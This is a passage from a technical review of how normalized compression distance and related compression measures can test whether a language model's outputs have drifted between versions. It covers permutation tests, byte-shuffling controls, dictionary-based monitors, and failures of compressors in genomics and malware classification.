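The guarantee requires that the two sets of responses differ only in the model version that produced them. If an evaluator collected the old responses in March and the new ones in June, a change in the provider's servers or safety filters could also produce a significant result. A null test can reveal such problems by comparing two independent samples of the same model, as Kaplan does, which should show no difference. For a drift test, the two samples should come from different days, ideally as far apart as the old and new samples. If such comparisons produce p-values below 0.05 much more than 5% of the time, something other than the version is affecting the responses.

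A significant result shows only that the responses to these prompts have changed. How well that result generalizes to other prompts depends on the number of independent questions, not the number of responses. Kaplan writes six paraphrases of each question but treats the whole question as the unit of analysis, because the answers to paraphrases are correlated. An evaluator can likewise estimate a confidence interval for the average E by drawing whole questions at random with replacement, recomputing the average, and repeating this many times.

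### Why the test can miss real drift

The permutation test limits false alarms, but it does not ensure that E is above zero whenever the versions differ. That depends on the distance. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, rely on a condition called negative type. A distance d has negative type if, for any texts x₁, x₂ and so on, and any weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to zero,

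Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ d(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ 0

With such a distance, the true value of E, which unlimited responses would give, is never negative. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) gives a stricter condition, strong negative type, under which the true E is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Ordinary distances between points in space meet both conditions. For the NCD, *Text Classification with Compression Algorithms* (2012) states that positive semidefiniteness, which would imply negative type, cannot be proved.

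A simple case shows that even a perfect compressor would not satisfy the stricter condition. Take four unrelated paragraphs A, B, C and D that all compress to the same size. The old version responds with A and B half the time and with C and D the other half. The new version responds with A and C or with B and D, equally often. An old and a new response always share exactly one paragraph, so their NCD is 0.5. Two responses from the same version are identical half the time, at distance 0, and otherwise share nothing, at distance 1, so their average distance is also 0.5. E is therefore 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, although the two versions never give the same response. For example, A might be advice to rent and B the reasons for renting, while D is advice to buy and C the reasons for buying. The new version then gives each piece of advice with the reasons for the other, and collecting more responses would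 not help detect this, because each paragraph is as common as before.

Saturation, where all distances are near 1, is a more ordinary cause of missed drift. d(P,Q), d(P,P) and d(Q,Q) are then almost equal, so E is close to 0. *Non-Parametric Methods Applied to the N-Sample Series Comparison* (2012) gives an example with random numbers from two bell curves, one with a larger spread than the other. With the compressor zlib, the NCD is very close to 1 whether the two samples come from the same curve or from different ones.

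A non-significant result therefore means little unless the evaluator knows how large a change the test would have detected. To find this out, Kaplan creates drift of known strength by fine-tuning a model on data with a controlled share of harmful advice. Someone without access to the weights could instead add an instruction to the system prompt in a known share of calls and find the smallest share that the test detects. This share may be fairly large, because E shrinks with the square of the proportion of responses that change.

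### Choices that affect the result

Tieman and Markou compared single responses rather than joining all of a version's responses into one file and computing a single NCD. They found that joining the responses pushed the distances toward their upper limit.

In the earlier example, responses are at a distance of 0.75 because each has 100 bytes of compressed content in common with all others from its version and 300 bytes of its own. In a stream of 50 responses, the shared content takes up space only once, so the stream compresses to 15,100 bytes. Two streams from the same version compress together to 30,100 bytes, which gives a distance of 15,000/15,100, or 0.993. If the new version replaces the shared content with something completely different, the distance between single responses rises from 0.75 to 1, but the distance between streams rises only from 0.993 to 1.

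The order in which two texts are joined slightly affects their compressed size, so a program that always puts the old response first can raise a false alarm. The order then depends on the true labels, and reshuffling the labels cannot undo that. Averaging the NCD over both orders solves the problem, as in the 2012 text classification paper. Tieman and Markou used a fixed order, but their main results hardly changed when they reversed it or averaged over both orders.

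**The compressor.** Tieman and Markou compared several compressors on responses from 16 of their models to 15 prompts. They also generated artificial sequences to test what each compressor can carry over from one text to the next. Some pairs followed the same statistical rules about which byte tends to come after which, but didn't necessarily share any long string. The last column gives the additional saving for these pairs, in percentage points. Context tree weighting (CTW) is a statistical compressor like PPMd.

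| Compressor | Mean NCD of responses | Pairs at 0.95 or above | Saving from shared rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPMd | 0.795 | 3.0% | 13.0 |
| bzip2 | 0.737 | 0.5% | 8.7 |
| CTW (byte-level) | 0.934 | 39.4% | 4.4 |
| LZMA | 0.686 | 0.1% | 3.7 |
| gzip | 0.779 | 1.3% | 3.6 |

Each compressor has its own scale, so a low mean distance is not a sign of quality. NCDs from gzip can't be compared with NCDs from PPMd, and a baseline is valid only for the compressor and settings that produced it. Byte-level CTW is a poor choice for these texts because almost two fifths of its distances are saturated. The compressors mostly agreed on which models were far apart, and their rank correlations with PPMd were between 0.89 and 0.95. But two versions of one model are likely to differ less than two different models do, and PPMd detects a habit of phrasing that never repeats word for word more easily than gzip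 does.

An evaluator should choose the compressor before looking at the results. Someone who tries five compressors at the 5% level and reports the best result could have a false-alarm rate of up to 25%.

A compressor has little material to learn from in short responses. In Tieman and Markou's collection, half of the responses were no longer than about 650 bytes, and a tenth were no longer than about 70. With artificial sequences of 1,289 bytes, shared rules saved 16 percentage points with PPMd but less than 2 with byte-level CTW, which caught up only at almost 4,000 bytes. For prompts that call for a one-word answer, counting the answers is better than compressing them. Very long responses can exceed gzip's 32-kilobyte window.

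### The byte-shuffling control

Response length affects the NCD, and so does the frequency of certain characters, such as the asterisks and vertical bars of formatted text. As a control, Tieman and Markou estimate how much of a distance comes from these two sources by putting the bytes of every response in random order and computing the distance again. The shuffled response has the same length and the same number of each byte, but no words, phrases or sentences. They shuffle each response 20 times and average the results. Using 320 shuffles changed the outcome for a typical response by only 0.4%.

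They then use a regression to estimate what the shuffled distance predicts. For each prompt q and each pair of models i and j, they fit

d(i,j,q) = α(q) + β(q) · s(i,j,q) + ε(i,j,q)

where d is the average NCD of the real responses, s is the average NCD of the shuffled ones, and α and β are the intercept and slope that fit best across all 703 pairs of models. The remainder ε is the part of the distance that length and byte counts do not predict. It is positive if two models are further apart than expected and negative if they are closer.

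Subtracting s from d would assume a slope of 1. The actual slopes ranged from 1.03 to 7.65 depending on the prompt, with a mean of 3.13. At the mean slope, when a difference in length raises the shuffled distance by 0.02, the real distance rises by about 0.06. Subtraction would remove only a third of that rise, and the rest would be mistaken for drift.

This regression does not work for two versions of one model, because they provide only one cross-version distance per prompt and two baselines. Borrowing Tieman and Markou's slopes is also unsafe, because the slopes vary widely between prompts and Tieman and Markou fitted new ones when they moved from distances between models to distances within a model.

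One workable adaptation is to fit the regression to pairs of individual responses. The evaluator draws an additional calibration sample from the old version and regresses the NCD of each pair on the NCD of the same pair after shuffling, with a separate intercept for every prompt. Since E adds two cross-version distances and subtracts two within-version ones, the intercepts cancel, and only the slope b matters:

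E(adjusted) = E − b · E(shuffled)

E(shuffled) is the same statistic computed from the shuffled responses. The permutation test can use the adjusted value. The test remains valid because the calibration responses are not part of it, so b is the same for every labeling.

The adjusted value can depend heavily on b. If E is 0.20 and E(shuffled) is 0.03, it is 0.17 with the smallest of Tieman and Markou's slopes and −0.03 with the largest. If the old version's responses are all about the same length, the calibration sample cannot determine b precisely, and reporting E and E(shuffled) side by side is more honest. A large E with an E(shuffled) near zero points to a change in words, phrasing or structure. If both are large, length or formatting has changed, perhaps along with other things.

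The control should help to interpret E rather than replace it, because the adjustment could remove some of the evidence of drift. For example, a model that begins to refuse requests may do so in a single sentence, and the shorter responses are then part of the drift. The adjustment also leaves some superficial differences in place. Shuffling a response destroys the rows and columns of any table in it, so an increase in the use of tables can still affect the adjusted result.

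### Judging new responses by a model of the old ones

Another kind of test uses conditional code length, the compressed size of a response after the compressor has read a pool of other responses. Ryabko, Guskov and Selivanova (2017) turn this into a formal procedure in *Using data-compressors for statistical analysis of problems on homogeneity testing and classification*. To apply it to drift, the evaluator makes one pool from half of the old responses and another from half of the new ones, compresses each remaining response after each pool, and records which pool gives the shorter result. The counts form a 2×2 table, with rows for old and new responses and columns for the two pools. If nothing has changed, both rows should show the same proportions, apart from chance, even if one pool happens to be more useful for all responses. A standard test for 2×2 tables then gives the p-value.

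Ryabko and colleagues proved that the false-alarm rate stays below the chosen level with any compressor, provided the counts are large enough for the table test. They also proved that the test eventually detects any difference, while the NCD version of E has no such guarantee. But this guarantee requires the number and length of the texts to keep growing, a compressor that approaches the theoretical limit, and sources with limited memory whose statistics do not change along the text. Responses of a few hundred words are far from meeting these conditions. The method also uses half of the responses as pools and ignores the size of each length difference.

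### A running monitor

Daily drift tests need a simpler method. A monitor can build one fixed compression model from the old version's responses and measure how well it compresses each new response. The compressor zstandard can do this by training a dictionary, a file of strings that are common in a set of samples, and using it to compress other texts. Hurwitz and colleagues describe the same technique for classification, with one dictionary per class. The dictionary is especially useful for short texts because, as RocksDB's *dictionary compression* (2021) explains, compressors of this type normally start with an empty dictionary, and a small input ends before they have added much to it.

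The monitor works as follows:

1. Collect responses from the old version to a fixed set of prompts. Train a dictionary on one part of them and set the rest aside.
2. Compress each response in the reserved part with the dictionary and record its bits per byte, which is eight times the compressed size divided by the original size. A response of 2,000 bytes that shrinks to 700 has 2.8 bits per byte.
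3. At regular intervals, send the same prompts to the current version and compute the bits per byte of its responses in the same way.
4. Compare the two sets of numbers, and raise an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain.

The reserved responses are essential. The dictionary contains strings from the training responses, so those responses compress unusually well. Compared with them, even new responses from an unchanged version would seem to have drifted.

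Documentation for zstandard hosted on Mintlify recommends training a dictionary on more than 100 samples, with a total size about 100 times that of the dictionary. A dictionary of the default size, 112,640 bytes, therefore needs about 11 megabytes of text, or more than 5,600 responses of 2,000 bytes. A dictionary of 20,000 bytes needs only about 1,000 such responses, but holds fewer strings.

Existing tools can handle the comparison in the fourth step. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, industrial monitoring software commonly uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for continuous measurements and the Population Stability Index for categorical data. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the shares of old and new responses that fall below each value and uses the largest gap between them. With 1,000 independent responses from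 each version, a gap of about 6 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. Repeated responses to the same prompt don't meet the test's assumption of independence, so it is safer to average the bits per byte for each prompt first and compare the versions prompt by prompt.

A daily test at the 5% level would produce about 18 false alarms a year from a model that never changes, and one at the 0.1% level would produce about one every three years. The prompts should stay the same from day to day. If the monitor used ordinary customer traffic, a new topic in the customers' questions would raise the bits per byte without any change in the model. The dictionary should still be the one built from the original version's responses, because retraining it on recent responses would make slow drift part of the baseline.

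Unlike E, bits per byte can rise or fall when a model drifts, so the alarm has to cover both directions. They rise if the new responses contain unfamiliar phrases, and fall if the new version repeats the old one's common phrases more often. They may also barely change. For example, if the share of responses that recommend renting goes from 60% to 90%, the usual phrases for both recommendations are probably already in the dictionary. A pointer to one takes up about as much space as a pointer to the other, so the monitor may miss the change.

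## What has compression shown about the outputs of language models?

No published study appears to have computed the NCD between successive versions of a language model, or between a model before and after fine-tuning. *You've Changed* is closest in purpose. It tests whether a model has changed by comparing linguistic and psycholinguistic features, rather than compressed sizes, of two samples of its text. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reviews ways of checking a model through its responses and notes that they aim to identify which of several models a provider is serving. That is different from testing whether a model that has kept its name still behaves as it did when someone evaluated it. None of the reviewed methods uses compression.

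The existing evidence comes from comparisons between different models and between models and people. It shows what compression distances respond to in model outputs and which choices make them less effective.

### Distance between models and shared mistakes

Tieman and Markou collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of 38 models, about 190,000 responses in all. They used PPMd to compute the NCD between every pair of models on each prompt, then removed the part predicted from byte-shuffled copies of the responses, which left the residual.

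To test whether the residual reflects anything important, Tieman and Markou compared it with the models' mistakes on ten benchmarks unrelated to the prompts. Each model answered every question five times. For each pair of models, they calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer in cases where at least one was wrong. They corrected this rate for chance, because almost every model tends to choose certain wrong answers. A corrected score of 0 means two models share wrong answers as often as chance predicts, and 1 means complete agreement on wrong answers.

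Models that were further apart tended to share fewer mistakes. Controlling for the two models' accuracy and how much their responses differed in meaning, the rank correlation between the residual and the corrected score averaged −0.216 over the ten benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.309 to −0.122. The correlation was negative on every benchmark, from −0.031 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, to −0.452 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. But on six of the ten, the benchmark's own confidence interval included zero.

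The effect is modest. The square of −0.216 is about 0.05, so the residual accounts for roughly 5% of the differences in rank that the other factors leave unexplained. The result also depends somewhat on how it is calculated. When the calculation leaves out differences in meaning, the correlation is −0.148 using ranks of the models' accuracies and −0.077 using raw accuracies, and the interval for raw accuracies includes zero. Tieman and Markou prefer ranks because the relationship with accuracy is curved.

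A compression distance therefore contains some information about skill, even when it comes from casual prompts that have no right answer. Two versions with a large residual between them may be somewhat more likely to fail on different questions. But the link is far too weak for the distance to replace a benchmark. The link also concerns only questions with right answers, so it is no evidence that the distance detects shifts in values.

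### Compression and meaning

Tieman and Markou measured differences in meaning by embedding each response, averaging the similarity between two models' responses to the same prompt, and subtracting that average from 1. Over the 703 pairs of models, this semantic distance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with raw NCD and 0.79 with the residual.

Removing the influence of length and byte counts thus made the compression distance track differences in meaning more closely, even though a compressor has no access to meaning. This is probably because models that give the same kind of answer to a prompt also use many of the same words and phrases. A drift test based on the NCD should therefore detect many of the changes in meaning that an embedding detects. However, these correlations describe averages over thousands of responses, so they do not show that the NCD between two individual responses indicates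 whether they agree.

Tieman and Markou repeated the analysis with two stronger embedding models. The table gives the average rank correlations with shared wrong answers, holding accuracy fixed in every row:

| Measure | MiniLM | text-embedding-3-small | Qwen3-Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual, holding semantic distance fixed | −0.216 | −0.128 | −0.106 |
| Semantic distance, holding the residual fixed | +0.160 | +0.054 | +0.024 |
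| Semantic distance alone | −0.019 | −0.093 | −0.106 |

The correlation for the residual shrinks by half with the strongest embedding. MiniLM, the embedding in the main analysis, processes only the first 256 tokens of a response, while the other two process nearly all of it. Part of the compressor's advantage over MiniLM may have come from processing more of each response. The intervals exclude zero with both stronger embeddings, but only narrowly with Qwen3-Embedding (−0.199 to −0.013).

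The residual alone has a correlation of −0.148, not far from the −0.106 of semantic distance alone with Qwen3-Embedding. When the analysis includes both, only the residual still has an association, and it is weaker. Adding PPMd would therefore give a little more information to someone who already compares versions with a good embedding. Relying on the compressor might also lose less information than expected when no embedding model is available.

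### Why the size of a raw distance misleads

Without the correction for length and byte counts, the relationship was reversed, and models further apart by raw NCD shared slightly more mistakes. Holding accuracy fixed, Tieman and Markou found an average correlation with shared mistakes of +0.101 for raw NCD and +0.150 for the NCD of the byte-shuffled responses. They suggest this may be because byte counts reflect vocabulary and formatting habits unrelated to how a model solves problems.

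Two pairs of models can have nearly the same raw NCD but different residuals. IBM's Granite and the Hermes model had a raw NCD of 0.675 and a residual of −0.047, which placed them among the closer pairs. GPT-5.6 and Grok had a raw NCD of 0.678 but a residual of +0.013. In the sample responses that Tieman and Markou print, Granite and Hermes wrote closely matching one-line titles, while GPT-5.6 and Grok expressed the same meaning with different amounts of elaboration.

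A raw distance can still show that something has changed, since the permutation test is valid with any distance. But a larger distance does not necessarily mean a larger change. An update that makes a model put everything in tables could easily produce a larger raw NCD than one that makes it reason differently.

Two versions alone provide too few distances to compute the residual, but adding a panel of other models would provide enough. Tieman and Markou describe each model by a profile of its residuals against all 38 and measure the distance between profiles. This distance was less sensitive to the choice of embedding than the residual was, with a correlation of −0.227 under MiniLM and −0.188 under Qwen3-Embedding. An evaluator could profile the old and new versions against a panel and compare the two profiles, reusing the panel's stored responses after every update. The panel would have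 to stay the same because the profiles would depend on which models are in it.

### How much the compressor matters

Tieman and Markou also repeated the main analysis with other compressors. CTW here is a variant that codes each byte bit by bit and saturates less often than the byte-level program. The table shows the residual's correlation with shared mistakes, holding accuracy and semantic distance fixed:

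| Compressor | MiniLM | text-embedding-3-small | Qwen3-Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPMd | −0.216 | −0.128 | −0.106 |
| CTW (bit by bit) | −0.163 | −0.078 | −0.064 |
| bzip2 | −0.101 | +0.006 | +0.009 |
| gzip | −0.070 | +0.059 | +0.067 |

With gzip, the interval includes zero under all three embeddings, and the sign changes under the two stronger ones. The compressors rank in the same order as in the experiment with artificial sequences, where PPMd saved the most from shared statistical rules and gzip saved the least. The part of the distance that predicts shared mistakes seems to come from habits of phrasing and structure that rarely repeat word for word.

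An ordinary comparison of compressors shows little of this loss. The gzip and PPMd residuals have a rank correlation of 0.91, which looks like close agreement. An evaluator who chose gzip for convenience and checked it against PPMd in this way would probably be satisfied, but could still lose the most informative part of the signal.

Much of gzip's weakness disappears in a second version of the analysis. Some models are far from all others because their responses are unusually long or have an unusual style. Tieman and Markou therefore subtracted each model's typical distance from the NCD, and its typical level of shared mistakes from the outcome, leaving only what was specific to each pair. Under MiniLM, the correlation was then −0.257 with PPMd and −0.221 with gzip, and neither shrank much under the stronger embeddings.

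The drift statistic E resembles this second analysis because it subtracts each version's own baseline from the distance between the versions. Gzip may therefore do better in a drift test than the table suggests. PPMd is still the safer choice because it gave negative correlations in every form of the analysis.

### Repeated responses from one model

Tieman and Markou measured each model's within-version baseline by pairing the first 25 responses to each prompt with the last 25 and averaging the NCDs. The mean over all models and prompts was 0.614.

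Models differed fairly consistently across prompts in how much their responses varied. The statistic Kendall's W is 0 if the ranking of the models has no consistency from prompt to prompt, and 1 if it is the same on every prompt. W was 0.54 for the NCD and 0.36 for semantic distance, so the NCD baseline separates models more consistently than the embedding baseline does. But 0.54 is well below 1, so a baseline from one set of prompts may not suit another.

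Models whose responses varied more in NCD usually varied more in meaning too, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two averages. If an update made a model more repetitive, both measures would normally show it. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B varied more in NCD than its variation in meaning predicted, and Mistral-Nemo varied less. In 115 of the 703 pairs of models, the model that varied more in NCD varied less in meaning. Tieman and Markou do not conclude that compression captures something beyond meaning here, because they did not test the within-model distances against an independent outcome.

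Two pairs in the collection each consist of one model in two different settings. Their residuals fell below the color scale, which Tieman and Markou had based on pairs of different models. The method evidently identifies such configurations as very closely related. A drift test must detect the difference between them, which is harder and which Tieman and Markou did not attempt.

### Whole responses against first characters

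PhyloLM (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) infers how language models are related by treating their outputs like genes. It takes the first four characters of each continuation of a prompt and calculates a genetic distance from how often each string occurs. Tieman and Markou ran its published code on 30 of their 38 models, with 128 math prompts and 32 responses to each, because the other eight models were no longer available.

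PhyloLM's distance was not associated with shared mistakes, whether or not the analysis held the residual fixed. With PhyloLM's distance held fixed, the residual's correlation with shared mistakes was −0.112, but on 30 models the interval included zero (−0.232 to +0.008). When the analysis removed each model's typical level, the correlation was −0.270 and the interval excluded zero. PhyloLM's distance and the residual also ranked the pairs of models very differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.10.

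The comparison is somewhat unfair to PhyloLM, which was designed for models that continue a bare piece of text. Most providers now offer models only through a chat interface, where the first four characters are usually the opening of a reply. An update that replaced "Sure" with "Certainly" at the start of every response would therefore produce a large PhyloLM distance but hardly affect the NCD of responses a few hundred words long. PhyloLM would not detect an update that changed only the advice at the end, while the NCD could at least reflect the new wording.

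The eight missing models also point to a practical problem. An evaluator who wants to compare versions later has to save enough responses from the old version before the provider withdraws it.

### Where compression separates models from people

*The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler quantity, the compression ratio of a single text, which is its size after gzip compression divided by its original size. The paper compared human and model text in three settings.

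In the first, people and six models had continued the same openings. Hadad and colleagues restricted the main comparison to continuations of 466 to 489 words, because length affects the ratio. The model texts compressed better on average, although word frequencies were about equally even in the two groups. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini used a comparatively varied vocabulary, but their texts were still more compressible than people's. The regularity in their texts evidently came from how they arranged words, which a count of distinct words would miss.

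The difference between model and human text grew with length. After about 20 sentences, the compressibility of human text leveled off, while that of model text kept rising. Ordinary chat responses are often much shorter than 20 sentences, so a drift test has far less regularity to detect.

The second setting was Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that the model Grok produces partly by rewriting Wikipedia. Across 9,279 matched articles, Hadad and colleagues found that a clear difference emerged at around 50 sentences and narrowed as the texts approached 500. They attribute the narrowing partly to Grok mostly rewriting the beginnings of articles and leaving more human text further down. In a drift test, a change confined to one part of a long response could similarly become harder to detect if the whole response is compressed.

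The result reversed in the third setting, where posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, were slightly less compressible than human posts on Reddit. The gap narrowed after about 25 sentences. Hadad and colleagues point to the short, fragmented texts, and suspect that prompts for casual conversation led the agents to write less regularly. Whether model text is more or less compressible than human text therefore depends on the task and the instructions, so a monitor that tracks bits per byte could raise an alarm because someone has edited the system prompt.

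Hadad and colleagues also trained a classifier on a broader set of measures. One was conditional compression, the compressed size of the second half of a text after the compressor has processed the first. Others were the change in the compression ratio as a text gets longer and the rise in the ratio when the words in each sentence are shuffled. They used the NCD only to measure the distance between a text and its own word-shuffled copy. Some measures needed no compressor, such as vocabulary richness and the spacing between repeated words.

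The classifier distinguished human from model text with an accuracy of 93% in the first setting, 85% in the second and 88% in the third. The first figure is only about seven points higher than the accuracy of always answering "model", which would be right about 86% of the time because the corpus contains six model continuations for every human one. The other measures must have contributed much of the classifier's success, since it did well on Moltbook, where the compression ratio barely separated the groups.

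Four of the six models were Llama models in two sizes, each with a base version and an "Instruct" version fine-tuned from it to follow instructions. The classifier identified the exact source of a text with 65% accuracy, but its accuracy rose to 93% when it only had to choose between human, GPT and Llama. This suggests that most of its errors were between members of the same family. This is the most relevant result for drift, because successive versions of one model are also closely related.

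Instruction tuning made the Llama texts more variable and moved their measures closer to those of human text. This is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison in the compression literature on model outputs, but turning a base model into an assistant is a much bigger change than most updates. Hadad and colleagues also did not compute the NCD between the two versions' responses or measure how much each version's responses varied when it was given the same opening again.

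### Using compression to attribute text

Programmers and researchers have also built detectors that assign a text to a source by how well it compresses with known examples. Thinkst's *Meet ZipPy, a fast AI LLM text detector* (2023) introduced an early one. According to the *ZipPy* documentation, the program starts its compressor with a dictionary of model-written text, much as a drift monitor starts with a dictionary of the old version's outputs.

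Almeida, Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *AIDetx*, built one compression model from human text and another from machine text, then classified each new text by which model compressed it better. Their method reached F1 scores above 97% and 99% on two datasets. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found.

Berchtold, Mitrović and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Text with GZIP-KNN*, used the NCD directly. Their program computes the distance between a new text and every labeled example, then takes the majority label among the closest ones. They tested it on answers by people and by GPT-3.5 to questions about finance, medicine and other subjects. With only 100 labeled examples, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 65% to 75% for three classifiers that required training. With 5,000 examples, its accuracy had leveled off at about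 89%, while the other three reached 90% to 94%.

This pattern suggests that a compression distance is most useful when responses are scarce, as in the first hours after an update. But the plateau suggests that collecting more responses will not necessarily make up for any relevant differences the NCD does not capture.

The same technique can also identify which model wrote a text. Dejan's *Which AI wrote this?*, a public tool, uses gzip distances and nearest neighbors to compare a pasted text with 246 stored outputs from five sources, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. Dejan credits the method to a paper that Lee and colleagues presented at the MobiSys conference in 2024. Dejan warns that longer texts give more reliable answers, but publishes no accuracy figures. The stored outputs have broad labels such as "Claude", so the tool does not distinguish between versions of a model.

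All these detectors rely on differences that are probably larger than those between versions of a model. A person and GPT-3.5 answer a medical question in visibly different styles, but an update may change only some of a model's advice and leave most of its style intact.

### From different models to different versions

Fine-tuning seems to make smaller differences than those between other pairs of models. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compares 66 fine-tuned models with their original models and measures each difference as a KL divergence per byte of text. The median was 0.40 bits per byte, compared with 0.95 for randomly chosen models of the same type and 2.2 for models of different types.

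Fine-tuning thus moved a typical model less than half the distance between two models of the same type, and less than a fifth of the distance between types. These distances were computed from the models' probabilities and can't be converted into NCDs. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that a distance measure that distinguishes among 38 models from 20 providers will also distinguish a model from its successor.

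Tieman and Markou had to rank hundreds of pairs of models whose responses differed in length, style and skill. A comparison of versions has the advantage that it only has to establish whether two sets of responses differ by more than chance. More responses make smaller differences detectable, provided the distance registers them at all. Nobody has measured whether the NCD registers the effects of fine-tuning.

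The missing experiment would not be difficult. A researcher could fine-tune copies of an open-weight model on increasing shares of altered examples, as Kaplan does, and collect 50 responses to each of 100 prompts from every copy. The permutation test would show the smallest change that PPMd, gzip and an embedding can each detect, and null tests on the unaltered model would check for false alarms. Training some copies only on new formatting and others only on new recommendations would separate values from style. A smaller first step would need no new responses, because Tieman and Markou's collection already contains the same models in two settings, with about 50 responses to every prompt.

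## Where have compression distances failed in other fields?

Biologists, security researchers and computer scientists have used compression distances for more than twenty years and have seen them fail in several ways. Some failures come from a compressor's limited memory, some from how the data is stored, and some from differences in meaning that barely change the bytes. Most of these failures could also occur when comparing model responses.

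### Repeats that are too far back

Many compressors can't use a repeat that is too far back in the file. Cebrián, Alfonseca and Ortega (2005) studied this limit in *Common Pitfalls Using the Normalized Compression Distance* by measuring the distance from files to themselves, which should be near 0. Cebrián Ramos (2007) describes such experiments in the thesis *Using Algorithmic Information Theory and Stochastic Modeling to Improve Classification*. The test files included books, news articles, program code and a scanned picture. For each file, Cebrián Ramos computed the NCD between the first n bytes and an identical copy, for increasing values of n.

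With gzip, the distance between a piece and itself stayed below about 0.1 until the piece reached 32 kilobytes, the size of gzip's window. It then jumped to about 0.9 and rose slowly toward 1. The jump is abrupt because every string in the second copy is exactly one file length after its match in the first, so all the matches move out of the window together. Cebrián Ramos illustrates this with a toy compressor and the seven-letter string "drdobbs", whose distance to itself rises from 0.14 to 1 when the window shrinks from seven bytes to six.

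bzip2 fails more gradually. It cuts a file into blocks of up to 900 kilobytes and rearranges each block so that identical characters end up next to each other. Pieces of up to 450 kilobytes fit into one block together with their copies, and their distance to themselves was usually between 0.2 and 0.3. For larger pieces, part of the copy falls into a second block, and the distance rose to as much as 0.9. bzip2's "fast" setting uses blocks of 100 kilobytes, which lowers the limit to 50 kilobytes per text.

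Cebrián Ramos recommends keeping the combined size of the two texts within 64 kilobytes for gzip or one block for bzip2. The alternative is PPMZ, which has no window or block. With PPMZ, the distance between a file and itself never rose much above 0.10 at any size, but it is much slower.

Single chat responses are rarely long enough to cause this problem, since a response of 2,000 characters takes up about 2 kilobytes, but pools of responses reach the limit quickly. If an evaluator joins 50 such responses into a 100-kilobyte pool and uses gzip to measure the conditional code length of a new response, only about the last 16 responses in the pool affect the result.

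A single transcript of a long task, such as a coding session, can exceed gzip's window. Suppose that all transcripts begin with the same 10 kilobytes of project documentation, have nothing else in common, and compress equally well throughout. If they are 30 kilobytes long, gzip can reuse the documentation, and the distance between two of them is about 0.67. If an update makes them 35 kilobytes long, gzip can no longer reuse the documentation from one new transcript when it compresses the next, and the distance between two new transcripts is 1. The distance between an old and a new transcript, averaged over both orders, is 0.86. Compared only with the old baseline of 0.67, this looks like a large change, although the transcripts have only become a little longer. The statistic E, which subtracts both baselines, is only about 0.05, but it has lost much of its sensitivity because the new version's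 distances are saturated.

### Genomes

The most extreme example of large distances between identical texts comes from genomics. Gzip put mitochondrial genomes at distances of 0.5 to 1 from their own copies, while PPMZ gave almost 0. Vitányi adds that bzip2 also did considerably worse than PPMZ.

The window seems to be only part of the explanation. A mammal's mitochondrial genome has only about 16,500 bases, so at one byte per base the first copy should still be within gzip's window. Vitányi notes that the quality of the compressor matters too. Dictionary compressors usually compress DNA very little because, as Cebrián Ramos explains, each base is hard to predict from the ones before it. DNA's small alphabet also makes its groupings more sensitive to noise. When Cebrián Ramos added random noise to books and to mitochondrial genomes, the groupings of both survived fairly large amounts, but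 the genome groupings deteriorated faster.

Genomics researchers fixed the problem by switching to a statistical compressor such as PPMZ or to one designed for DNA. An evaluator of language models may face a similar choice if the responses are mostly numbers, identifiers or encoded data. It is then essential to check the distance from each response to its own copy, not just whether two responses fit into the compressor's window.

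### Large malware files

In *On normalized compression distance and large malware*, Borbely (2015) tested whether memory limits also lead to wrong classifications. The program sorted 500 malicious Android apps into four malware families by comparing each app with one randomly chosen reference sample per family and picking the nearest. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Some of the apps were as large as 15 megabytes, so Borbely repeated the test with reference samples under 200 kilobytes, and then with small files for both the reference samples and the apps being classified. In the table, zlib is a library that implements gzip's compression method.

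| Compressor | All files | Small reference samples | Small files only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LZMA | 59.7% | 82.5% | 75.9% |
| PPMZ | 44.4% | 66.7% | 75.9% |
| zlib | 33.3% | 29.2% | 37.9% |
| bzip2 | 29.8% | 75.4% | 89.7% |

bzip2 went from near chance to 75% simply because the reference samples were smaller. zlib hardly improved, probably because many files under 200 kilobytes are still too large for its window. Size was not the only influence, since LZMA did slightly worse when all files were small.

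PPMZ came closest to giving files a distance of 0 from themselves, but it was never the most accurate compressor. The self-distance check recommended above can therefore rule out an unsuitable compressor, but it can't identify the best one.

Borbely tried two ways of bringing similar parts of two files closer together. Interleaving cuts both files into chunks and alternates chunks from each file. The second method compares all the chunks and places the most similar ones side by side. With all the Android files, interleaving raised bzip2's accuracy from 29.8% to 46.4%, and matching similar chunks raised it to 52.2%. LZMA's accuracy rose only from 59.7% to 64.3%. Interleaving lowered zlib's accuracy at every chunk size, but matching raised it to 43.3%.

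These repairs can also lower accuracy, because cutting up a file separates repeats within it. On a set of smaller Windows malware files, bzip2 was already right 92.2% of the time, and every kind of rearrangement lowered its accuracy. The best chunk size also differed between compressors, and the improvements above are the best of several attempts. Borbely points out that labeled test data can settle such choices, but that there is no equally simple way to make them when the task is to find unknown groups. An evaluator looking for unknown drift has the same problem, and should fix the chunk size in advance.

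Long transcripts divide naturally into turns. Interleaving could place the old and new versions' replies to the same user message next to each other if both conversations follow the same script. If the conversations diverge, matching similar passages is safer.

Compression distances usually perform poorly when two texts differ greatly in size, as a search query and a document do. Granados Fontecha's (2012) thesis, *Analysis and Study on Text Representation to Improve the Accuracy*, deals with this by searching for passages instead of whole documents. The same approach might help find a short changed passage in a long response.

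The Lempel-Ziv Jaccard distance compares sets of substrings instead of compressing a joined file, so it is unaffected by how far apart two matching strings are. Hurwitz and colleagues report that it has been particularly successful on malware, where files are long.
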